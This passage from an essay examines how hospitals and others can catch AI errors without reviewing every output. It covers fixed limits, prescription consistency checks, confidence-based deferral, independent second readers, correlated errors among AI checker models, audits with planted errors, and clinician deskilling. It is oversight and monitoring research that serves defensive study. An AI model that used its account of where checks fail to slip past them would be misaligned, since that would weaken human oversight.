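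The other human rules also depend on somebody accepting the risk of error or answering for it. Hunton's *Manifest Error in Expert Determinations* notes that the parties to a contract accept that an arguably wrong decision may bind them. A patient has usually made no such agreement about an AI system. A court can punish the officer who gave a criminal order as well as the soldier who carried it out, but it cannot punish a diagnostic system. If a hospital tells its clinicians to follow the system except when it is clearly wrong, the hospital should therefore accept responsibility for the hidden errors they follow. A clinician who expects to be blamed for those errors has a reason to override the system whenever she feels uneasy, whatever the written rule is.

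## Ways to catch errors without reviewing every output

A hospital that lets clinicians override only clear mistakes still needs a way to find those mistakes without having clinicians reread every image. It can direct them to particular outputs, using either methods that don't require judging the diagnosis or methods in which someone judges the case independently.

### Limits fixed in advance

In the simplest safeguard, software checks each case against a written list of limits. It uses facts that are available before the system produces any output, such as the patient's age, the type of scanner and the action that would follow. If a case falls outside the limits, the software withholds the output and sends the case to a person.

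One entry on the list might exclude children because the makers tested the system only on adults. Another might let the system suggest a painkiller but forbid it to prescribe an opioid. The hospital can also require a person to approve any irreversible step. The system could then book a follow-up scan by itself, since a clerk can cancel it, but not an operation.

These limits apply even when nobody suspects an error. Whoever approves an operation does have to reconsider whether the patient needs it, but if 99 in 100 recommended operations are sound, the approver may begin to sign without looking. The hospital could ask for more than a signature, such as a specialist's own reading of the scan, recorded before the specialist sees the recommendation. That takes longer, but it applies only to the few cases in which a mistake would be permanent.

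A fixed limit causes extra errors when the system would have been more accurate than the clinician who replaces it. Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients are children, nobody has tested the system on children, and the hospital sends their X-rays to a clinician who reads 80% of them correctly. If the system would have read 90% correctly, the limit causes 20 extra errors. If the system would have read only 60% correctly, the limit prevents 40. The hospital cannot know which is true until someone tests the system on children, so it should treat the limit as provisional.

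The list also covers only the dangers its authors foresaw. A software update can make it outdated, so it should name the version the makers tested.

### Surface checks on a prescription

Software can run surface checks on every output and show a person only the failures. Suppose an AI system drafts a prescription for a six-year-old boy who weighs 20 kg. The drug's reference entry gives a single dose of 10 to 15 mg per kilogram, up to four times a day, and the liquid contains 50 mg per millilitre. A single dose for him should be 200 to 300 mg. The right prescription is 240 mg, or 4.8 ml, four times a day.

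The software compares the name and date of birth with the record, the weight with a chart of children's weights, and the dose with the permitted range. It also checks whether the volume multiplied by the concentration equals the dose. The next table shows what these checks would do with six wrong drafts.

| Error | What the draft states | Check that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Extra zero in dose and volume | 2,400 mg, 48 ml | Range, because the maximum is 300 mg |
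| Extra zero in volume only | 240 mg, 48 ml | Consistency, because 48 ml contains 2,400 mg |
| Prescription for another child | 240 mg, 4.8 ml, with a different name | Identity |
| Weight in pounds recorded as kilograms | 528 mg, 10.56 ml, for a weight of 44 kg | Weight for age |
| No reduction for the boy's kidney disease | 240 mg, 4.8 ml | None |
| Wrong drug for his illness | A normal dose of that drug | None |

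The fourth draft would give the boy 1.76 times the maximum dose, yet it passes the range check because the software calculates the range from the same wrong weight. A surface check can find an error only if it uses a fact that the error has not corrupted. The last two drafts pass every check. The hospital could catch the first of them by adding a check of the dose against kidney tests, but catching the second requires someone to reconsider the diagnosis.

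How the software responds to a failed check should depend on whether a correct prescription could also fail it. No correct prescription has the wrong name or a volume that contradicts the dose, so the software can block those drafts. It should not repair them, because a contradiction does not show which figure is wrong. A dose of 320 mg is slightly above the range but might be deliberate. It is a suspicious output in Quigley's sense, and the software can send it to a pharmacist as a query.

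Extra checks bring extra false alarms. Suppose 100 of 10,000 prescriptions are wrong, and the checks flag 60 of these and 2% of the correct ones. The pharmacist then reviews 258 prescriptions instead of 10,000, and 23% of those she reviews are wrong. If the hospital adds a check that finds five more errors but flags another 3% of the correct prescriptions, she has to review 560, and only 12% of those are wrong. She may begin to dismiss flags without reading them, and could then miss more errors than the new check finds.

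The court-filing experiment gives this approach some support, since the law students who could compare a recommendation with a quoted source caught most of the assistant's mistakes. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who unknowingly submitted a brief with six court cases that a language model had invented. A search of a legal database would have shown that none of the six existed.

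### Flags based on the system's confidence

Surface checks miss errors that look normal, but the system may report low confidence in those outputs. That helps only if its confidence is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of the outputs it gives 70% confidence are right.

Under a reject option, the system answers only when its confidence reaches a cut-off, and a person decides the other cases. Learning to defer adds an estimate of how well people do on the same cases. An image that is hard for the system may be just as hard for the clinician, and then passing it to her gains nothing. A simple procedure runs as follows:

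1. Collect past cases with verified answers.
2. Group them by the confidence that the system reported, and replace each reported figure with the share of that group that the system got right.
3. Have people judge a sample of the cases, and work out how often they are right at each level of confidence.
4. For each new case, look up both figures. If the system's accuracy is at least as high as people's, use its answer. Otherwise give the case to a person.
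5. Repeat the measurements when the system, the staff or the mix of cases changes.

The fourth step can also allow for the person's time. If her judgment takes *k* minutes and any error wastes *L* minutes, she should get the case only when she is more accurate than the system by more than *k* / *L*. If a judgment takes 5 minutes and an error wastes 600, she must be more accurate by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

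In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) built and tested a rule of this kind for fact-checking. They first asked 1,501 American adults to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw a calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true, from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the estimate was 50%, GPT-4o's verdict was no more accurate than chance, but participants were right 62% of the time. When the estimate was below 33% or above 69%, participants would have been right more often if they had accepted GPT-4o's verdict.

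Under the resulting rule, GPT-4o decided whenever its estimate was outside that range, and people judged the remaining statements, a little under half. In a second experiment with new participants, decisions under this rule were right 74.9% of the time, compared with 72.3% when participants judged every statement with GPT-4o's help. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. The gain in accuracy is small, but the rule also spared people more than half of the work.

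Confidence flags miss errors in outputs that the system rates as high-confidence. If a well-calibrated system assigns 95% confidence to each output in a group, about one in twenty of those outputs will be wrong without being flagged. A hospital that uses confidence flags therefore still needs surface checks on the outputs that no one reads.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that confidence is also harder to obtain from a language model than from an older prediction system. The fact-checking experiment used the probabilities GPT-4o assigned to "true" and "false" as its next word. When the researchers instead asked GPT-4o to state a probability, its accuracy fell to 67.5%, barely above the 66% achievable by calling every statement true. Developers of newer reasoning models do not make word probabilities easy to obtain, and the probabilities these models state often appear to be rounded.

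The confidence score may not be the best way to sort cases. For example, clinicians might do better than the system on images of patients with metal implants, however confident the system is. A hospital cannot test every possible group, because there are too many and some would look promising by chance. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) proposes a method for finding the groups in which human judgment is likely to add something. It applies the method to chest X-rays, comparing radiologists' assessments with those of eight algorithms.

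### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A clinician who has seen an AI system's answer can no longer give an independent opinion. In the hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI system judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides the case.

Berger and colleagues compared the tree with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and makes the final choice. Their ten datasets contained more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as finding lesions in colonoscopies, recognising fake hotel reviews and predicting rearrest. The tree was more accurate in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points overall.

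The advantage arises when the first person and the AI disagree. The last row of the table is calculated from the rounded averages above it.

| | Person who sees the AI's advice | Independent second person |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (21% of all cases): sides with the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong (13% of all cases): rejects the AI's answer | 80% | 47% |
| Right decisions in these disagreements, per 1,000 cases | 175 | 210 |

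People who saw the advice mostly kept their first answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. They avoided most of its errors this way, but missed a far larger number of correct answers. The second person had no first answer to defend but still caught fewer than half of the errors, because cases that mislead an AI system often mislead people too.

If people had accepted the AI's answer in all of these disagreements, they would also have made 210 right decisions per 1,000 cases. On these averages, the tree is better than advice because it loses less of the AI's accuracy, but it is rather poor at catching the AI's errors. But in the datasets where people with advice already did better than the AI alone, the tree raised accuracy further.

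The tree's accuracy depends heavily on the second person, who decides when the system and the first person disagree. In every 100 cases, the 95% diagnostic system and the clinician who is right 80% of the time disagree in 23, and the system is right in 19 of those. The tree therefore beats the system alone only if the second person is right in more than 83% of disagreements (19 ÷ 23). If errors are independent, using another clinician of the same ability makes the tree right 94.4% of the time, slightly less often than the system alone. Using a specialist who is right in 90% of cases raises the figure to 96.7%.

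Data from Berger and colleagues support putting the most skilled person second. In five datasets, they divided people into thirds by their accuracy without AI. For the least accurate third, the tree beat AI advice by 17 points when the second person came from the most accurate third, but did about one point worse than AI advice when the second person also came from the least accurate third.

When the AI's advice came with an explanation, the tree was still more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons, about equal in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved hotel reviews, where unaided people could tell real from fake only 51% of the time.

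The tree takes a lot of human work. No one reviews the AI's outputs directly, but one person still has to judge every case on its merits, and a second has to decide between 22% and 49% of cases, depending on the task. Berger and colleagues calculated the tree's results by pairing judgments that people had already made alone. In a working hospital, someone who knows that she gets only disputed cases may judge them differently.

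### Dividing the cases instead of sharing them

The fact-checking rule gave people only the doubtful cases but still showed them the AI's estimate. A radiology experiment suggests they might do as well or better without seeing the estimate.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists worked with or without the patient's clinical history, and with or without predictions from an AI system that used only the image. The researchers measured accuracy by agreement with the assessments of five experienced specialists.

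The system was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but its predictions did not improve their average performance. The predictions improved performance when the system was very confident and worsened it when the system was uncertain. Clinical history did improve performance, so the radiologists had useful information that the system lacked, but they combined it badly with the predictions.

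Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists made two mistakes with AI predictions. First, they gave the predictions too little weight. In the best-fitting estimates, they treated a prediction that should by itself have multiplied the odds of disease by 10 as if it multiplied the odds by about 1.8. Second, they treated the predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same X-ray. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), a separate experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI recommendations, also found that people gave the AI too little weight.

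From these data, the researchers calculated who should decide each case, given the system's prediction. For one condition, a cloudy area in the lung, the system should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If a missed diagnosis is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. If they combined the two kinds of information correctly, they should see the prediction much more often. The argument for separating their work from the system's therefore depends on mistakes that training might reduce. Agarwal and colleagues did not test the policy on new cases.

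The fact-checking experiment tested a division of labour in which people handled only the statements for which GPT-4o's estimates were uncertain. Overall accuracy was 74.9% when people saw the estimates and 74.7% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The estimates helped more when people had to decide every statement, raising accuracy from 68.9% to 72.3%. A display with only three levels, roughly "likely false", "uncertain" and "likely true", did as well as the exact figures.

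Participants also spent about 40% less time on a statement when GPT-4o was certain than when its estimate was 50%. People formally responsible for confident outputs may therefore check them only lightly, so if the hospital lets the system decide those cases, it loses less protection than it might expect.

If people review only the images the system is unsure about, nobody sees the clinical history of a patient whose image it reads with confidence. If that patient has the equivalent of Meehl's broken leg, only a fixed limit or a surface check can reveal it. The hospital must also make sure people can step in where a law such as Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires it.

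The best division of work between people and AI changes as AI systems improve. Agarwal and colleagues calculated how the fact-checking rule would perform with GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model that was right on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. The rule would still send 13.9% of the statements to people, but would raise accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The calculation assumes that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's.

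### A second AI system as checker

A hospital that cannot afford a second reader might have another AI system assess each case and call the clinician only when the two systems disagree. This check is less useful the more often both systems make the same mistake.

Several studies have measured shared errors among AI "judges", which are models that classify text or grade other models' answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a standard formula to convert a panel of *n* judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

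effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

Here *r* is the average correlation between two judges' errors. It was 0.39 for the nine judges in the study, which made them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. Another study, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), found an average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones.

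Buying the second system from another company helps only partly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer or had the same underlying design, and also when they were individually more accurate. Hossain and colleagues found particularly strong correlations among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Changing the type of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a different type of AI judge and found that both tended to be wrong on the same cases, so passing cases from one type to the other brought only small gains.

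Suppose the second system is also right on 95% of the X-rays. If its errors were independent of the first system's, it would repeat only 5% of the first system's mistakes. It would repeat 25% of them if the correlation between their errors were 0.21, and 42% if it were 0.39.

Disagreement between the two systems is still a useful signal. With a correlation of 0.21, they would disagree in about 750 of 10,000 cases, and the first system would be wrong in half of those. The clinician herself disagrees with the first system in 2,300 cases, of which only 400 are errors. Reviewing the cases where the systems disagree is therefore a far more efficient way to find errors than reviewing the cases where she disagrees, though she or a specialist must still decide which system is right.

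These correlations come from judgments about text, and a hospital would have to measure its own. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate the judges are and which mistakes they share. Giving the checker different evidence should also help. A second model that rereads the same image is likely to misread the same faint fracture, but one that compares the report with the patient's record can find a wrong name or a wrong wrist, even if both models make the same mistakes when reading fractures.

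### What happens after an objection

In each of these designs, a person eventually sees an output she may want to reject. If she does, she should normally pause and send the image to a specialist rather than substitute her own answer, without telling him what she or the system concluded. He then plays the same role as the second person in the hybrid confirmation tree, and the hospital benefits from his greater accuracy.

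Specialists' time limits how many cases the clinician can escalate. With the 95% system, she would send 2,300 of 10,000 cases if she escalated every disagreement, but 295 if she escalated only the reports that contradict themselves. A specialist with time for 300 extra readings could handle the 295, but 2,300 would create a long queue. The hospital also needs a rule for nights when no specialist is available. A splinted wrist can wait until morning, but a suspected stroke cannot, so the clinician has to act on the best evidence she has.

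Overrides are easier to study if clinicians write a short reason for each one. A clinician might record that a surface check failed, that she had information the system lacked, or that she read the image differently. After a few hundred overrides, the hospital could count how often overrides made for each reason corrected an error. But if only overrides require a written reason, busy staff have an incentive to follow the system, and may learn to choose whichever reason nobody questions. The hospital can reduce both problems by also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances.

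Audits should also include the outputs that clinicians accepted. Suppose clinicians override 50 of 1,000 outputs, and specialists find that 30 of the overrides corrected errors. The specialists then check a random 100 of the 950 accepted outputs and find that three were wrong. At that rate, the clinicians missed about 28 errors, nearly as many as they caught. The sample is small, so the true number of missed errors could be anywhere from about 10 to 80, but an audit of overrides alone would have missed all of them.

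*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracks nearly 400 radiologists and more than 100,000 scans after a hospital system introduced an AI tool that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the tool reported. By the second year, they rejected 12%. They may have learned that the tool was usually right, or they may have checked it less carefully as the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. An audit could help to explain the drop. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but deaths are too crude a measure to show how many of the tool's errors the radiologists accepted.

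Planted errors measure vigilance more directly. The hospital inserts outputs it knows are wrong, such as a report on the wrong wrist, and counts how many the clinicians reject. This is useful when the system is accurate, because real errors are then too rare to show quickly whether anyone would notice them. If clinicians caught 30 of 40 planted errors, the hospital could estimate that they catch between about 60% and 86% of errors of that kind. It could also ask clinicians who accepted a planted error whether they had noticed anything wrong.

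Planted errors are safest in archived cases, because the hospital has to withdraw every one before anyone acts on it. The hospital should also keep them rare, since frequent errors would make clinicians think the system is less reliable than it is and reject more of its correct answers. To measure that risk, it can include verified correct outputs in the same test and count how many of them clinicians override.

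A hospital should test whichever method it chooses on its own staff. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 studies of whether people rely on AI appropriately. The measures researchers tried had a positive effect in seven studies, a negative effect in five and no explicit effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used novices, who may respond to a warning or a delay differently from busy clinicians.

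## When the AI is much better than the person checking it

Sending a disputed image to a specialist helps only if the specialist can tell which reading is right. Suppose the hospital buys a system that is right in 99.9% of cases, while its best specialist is right in 90%. If their errors are independent, the specialist is wrong in 99 of every 100 disagreements, so nobody at the hospital can improve on the system by rereading its images. Staff can still catch a report that describes the wrong wrist, because noticing that doesn't require reading X-rays better than the system does.

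### Clear to whom

Whether a mistake is clear depends on who is checking and what checks she can make. The bookkeeper's whole-number total was a clear mistake to a manager who knew that exactly one invoice ended in pence, but it would have looked fine to someone who didn't know this. A correct answer can also look like a clear mistake to someone who knows less than whoever produced it.

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, played five games of go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory. On move 37 of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, at a stage when players normally preferred the third or fourth. Professional commentators at first suspected a mistake, and Lee thought for more than ten minutes before he replied. AlphaGo won the game, and players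 came to admire the move.

DeepMind's researchers later said that AlphaGo had put the chance of a human playing that move at about one in 10,000. Such an unusual move would have been evidence of an error only if AlphaGo's bad moves were unusual more often than its good ones, and nobody watching knew whether they were.

An illegal move would have been a clear mistake to anyone who knew the rules. A legal move is a mistake if the opponent has replies that leave the player worse off than another move would. A commentator who suspected an error could have looked for those replies. If they had ended in the capture of a large group of stones, even a player too weak to find them could have followed them on the board. But the commentators' first doubts were based on convention rather than on such replies, much as the clinician's doubt is based on her own reading of a faint line.

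This test is limited because a commentator who finds no such replies may have missed them. AlphaGo's win does not prove that the move was good either, since players often win despite mistakes. In the fourth game, AlphaGo again made moves that looked like blunders. This time they were blunders, and Lee won. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that AlphaGo made a mistake at move 79 but that its estimate of its chances did not fall until about move 87. For several moves, then, the program's confidence would have misled anyone who used it to tell a brilliant move from a bad one.

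### Whether the exception should shrink

One view is that people should override AI systems less as the systems improve, because an apparent error is increasingly likely to be the checker's own. As the earlier calculations showed, the more accurate the system, the higher the likelihood ratio a warning sign needs to justify an override. The sign may also become less informative. In those calculations, 40% of wrong reports and 1% of right ones contradicted themselves, a ratio of 40. If developers fix the obvious errors first, perhaps only 10% of the remaining wrong reports will contradict themselves. If the system also starts to make correct findings that clinicians don't understand, 2% of right reports may seem contradictory, which would reduce the ratio to 5.

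This argument is convincing for signs of a mistake that depend on the clinician's understanding. It does not apply to a report with another patient's name on it, which is wrong however advanced the system is. The exception should therefore cover only the clearest mistakes, like this one.

The opposing view is that the exception should stay wide, partly because AI systems fail in unfamiliar ways. A radiologist who can find hairline fractures will almost never miss a bone that has snapped in two, so her success with hard cases is good evidence about easy ones. An AI system might find the hairline fractures but miss the snapped bone because of a metal splint in the picture. A clinician who thinks such an accurate system could not make such a simple mistake may dismiss a real one. Lange objects that the system may also give none of the signs of doubt that a struggling human expert would.

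Another reason is that a system may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly without its record showing it. Suppose it misses a type of fracture that is invisible on an X-ray on the first day but appears on one two weeks later. If the hospital checked the system against specialists' readings of the first X-ray, the audit would count every miss as a correct answer, because the specialists missed those fractures too. The record could show 99.9% accuracy while patients kept returning in pain.

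Supporters of a wide exception also point out that nobody can hold an AI system to account. A hospital can question, retrain or dismiss a careless doctor, which gives doctors a reason to take care.

These concerns call for different remedies. If nobody is answerable for the system's errors, the hospital can accept responsibility for them, which protects patients better than letting a less accurate person replace the system's answers. To find a systematic error, the hospital has to audit the system's answers against later scans, since a clinician who sees one patient at a time is unlikely to notice the pattern. Lange thinks few current AI systems qualify as authorities, because their makers would have to show sustained accuracy, keep checking it, and give users a way to detect failures. The hospital therefore has to do this work before it narrows the exception.

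Unfamiliar failures are the best argument for leaving individual clinicians some discretion, because nobody can list such failures in advance. But they justify a wide power to stop and investigate, rather than a wide power to substitute one's own answer. When no specialist reads images better than the system, the clinician needs new evidence more than another opinion. She could order a more detailed scan, or splint the wrist and repeat the X-ray in two weeks. However, if she orders a scan for 2% of 10,000 patients, at least 190 of the 200 scans will be unnecessary, because a system that is right 99.9% of the time makes only about ten errors. The hospital might accept that for suspected strokes but not for sprained fingers.

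### Rare errors and attention

A clinician who handles 20 images a day with this system will encounter an error about once every 50 working days. If one error in ten is clear, she will encounter a clear mistake about once every two years, and an exception for clear mistakes is useful only if she is still looking for them.

Researchers have little direct evidence on how well clinicians catch errors this rare, but AI seems to affect how they examine images. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites two experiments. In one, doctors' eyes moved less when an AI tool was marking growths in the bowel. In the other, doctors became worse at finding breast cancer on mammograms when they expected AI support. Neither result shows how the doctors would have responded to a wrong output, and in the first experiment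 their eyes may have moved less partly because the tool was directing them to the right place.

If confident outputs are nearly always right, looking at them less closely, as people did in the fact-checking experiment, can be a sensible use of time. The hospital should therefore not count on clinicians to notice rare clear mistakes without help. Software can check the names on thousands of reports without becoming less thorough.

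### Loss of skill

People may also lose the ability to judge cases for themselves. Berger and colleagues call this a paradox of AI advice, because people keep the final say but can become worse at judging. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools draw a box around suspicious spots on the screen.

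Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after. The fall of six percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance.

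Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The centres performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, partly because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. The doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no data on inspection times. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary on the study, Zhou (2025) accepts that the researchers adjusted for such differences but thinks some confounding probably remains. Centres that started with high detection rates had the largest falls, which could reflect an unusually good first period.

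Another reason for caution is that with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, below the 28.4% they had achieved before the tool arrived. Trials have generally found that such tools raise detection, so if the only change had been a loss of unaided skill, one would expect the tool to make up for it. A heavier workload or a change in patients would have lowered detection both with and without the tool. But the difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could be due to chance, and doctors might also have done worse with the tool because they relied on it too much.

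A Norwegian trial did not find a similar decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

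| Doctors | Detection before AI | Detection with AI | Later detection without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish study, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4%, on days without AI |
| Norwegian trial, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after AI was removed |
| Norwegian trial, 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after AI was removed |

None of the Norwegian changes between the first and last periods was statistically significant. For experienced doctors, the plausible range runs from a 24% fall in the odds of detection to a 12% rise, which excludes a fall as large as the 31% estimated in Poland. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain, because several performed very few examinations in the last period and the group may have improved with practice anyway.

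Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), makes this explanation less persuasive. It analysed 4,712 colonoscopies at a centre where half the examination rooms had AI, and found that detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years. But Pedersen and colleagues note that three years is long enough for ordinary learning to hide a loss of skill.

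The evidence that AI use causes lasting loss of skill is weak. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review published in October 2026, found direct evidence in only one study, the Polish one. An override rule depends on doctors noticing the AI's errors, and none of the three studies tested whether they became worse at this.

The detection rate may also be a poor measure of what patients need. In the Japanese study, doctors working without AI found more than twice as many invasive cancers per examination. The letter *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026) suggests that AI may have distracted doctors with trivial growths. This is a serious possibility, but the randomised trial *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* does not support it. Doctors in that trial found about as many advanced adenomas with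 AI as without it, and most of the extra adenomas they found with AI were tiny.

Even a real loss of skill might not matter. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they no longer need to. Omer Ahmad, a gastroenterologist quoted in Rosenbluth's *¿La IA hace que los médicos se vuelvan peores?*, thinks AI is different because people have to supervise it in the long term, to notice if its performance changes as the world around it changes.

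Ahmad's point is a good reason to make sure some of the hospital's staff can still read X-rays, though not necessarily all of them, since surface checks don't require that skill. The specialists who audit the system do need it, so the hospital could have them regularly read X-rays without AI and compare their answers with later scans.

### Errors about what matters

A recommendation can be based on accurate facts and still be wrong about what matters to the person. Suppose a system recommends surgery for a broken wrist because surgery gives a 95% chance of full movement, compared with 85% for a cast. The patient cares for a husband with dementia and would rather risk some stiffness than leave him for two nights. She accepts both figures, but the recommendation is wrong for her because it gives too little weight to staying with him.

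She is usually the better judge of this, however well the system reads X-rays. Its record comes from questions whose answers can be checked, and no later scan can show how much those two nights mattered to her. People can misjudge how they will feel after a treatment, though, and a system that knew her well might predict her regrets better than she could. Even then, under Raz's independence condition, it may matter more that she decides for herself than that she decides correctly.

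People can also mistake a disagreement about facts for one about values. A useful test is whether the patient would still refuse surgery if she believed all the system's predictions. If she would, the disagreement is about what matters to her. If she refuses because she is sure her wrist will heal perfectly in a cast, she is disputing a prediction, and the system is probably right. Like the system, the clinician has no special knowledge of the patient's priorities, and should ask about them before overriding the recommendation on her behalf.

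The system can make this easier by reporting the chances of each outcome separately from its recommendation. If the screen shows only "surgery", the patient cannot tell that the system has ignored the two nights in hospital.

The same confusion can arise in Go. AlphaGo chose the moves that made winning most likely and ignored the size of the win. When it was ahead, it would sometimes give up points to make winning more certain. Someone who judged its play by points would have mistaken these moves for small errors.

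### Hard work that is easy to check

Some work is too difficult for the checker to do but easy for her to check. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to make 8,051, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 and 97 do.

Mathematical proofs are usually harder to check than this. In February 2026, OpenAI published an AI model's attempts at ten research-level problems. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. The expert has to follow the argument, which means judging the proof on its merits.

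Mathematicians can avoid much of this work with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. They write the definitions, the statement to be proved and the steps of the proof in code. A small program then rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow from the earlier ones under fixed rules. They can leave a gap by typing "sorry", but Lean marks it, so readers can find it without understanding the argument.

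In August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on long-standing problems, with a 249-page manuscript and Lean proofs. Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the AI system generated the arguments, and people helped translate them into Lean.

A Lean proof is most useful to a mathematician who is much weaker than the AI system. If a manuscript includes a complete one, she can run the checking program herself and see any faulty step, however advanced the mathematics is. Without one, she is in the same position as the commentators at move 37. A step may look wrong because it is wrong or because she doesn't understand it.

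Even a complete Lean proof may prove the wrong statement. Suppose a mathematician wants to prove something about every even number greater than 2, but mistypes a condition so that the formal statement covers only even numbers that are greater than 2 and less than 2. No such numbers exist, so the statement is true whatever it claims about them, and Lean will accept a very short proof. A real slip would be harder to spot, perhaps hidden in one of fifty definitions. Arkolith's *OpenAI Astra Puts AI Math Claims on a Proof Clock* notes that experts still have to validate the translation into code.

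Checking the statement still takes expertise, but it is usually much less work than checking the whole proof. The expert has to know what the problem means but does not have to be able to solve it.

No program can prove from an image that a wrist is broken, because nobody has a complete set of rules for what a fracture looks like. Other hospital work is closer to mathematics, because a program can check it against rules. An AI system might draw up a staff rota that would take a manager days to produce, and a short program could confirm that every shift has enough nurses and that nobody is working in two places at once. The manager would still have to make sure the list of rules was complete. If she left out the rule that one nurse cannot work nights, the rota could pass every check and still put him on the night shift.
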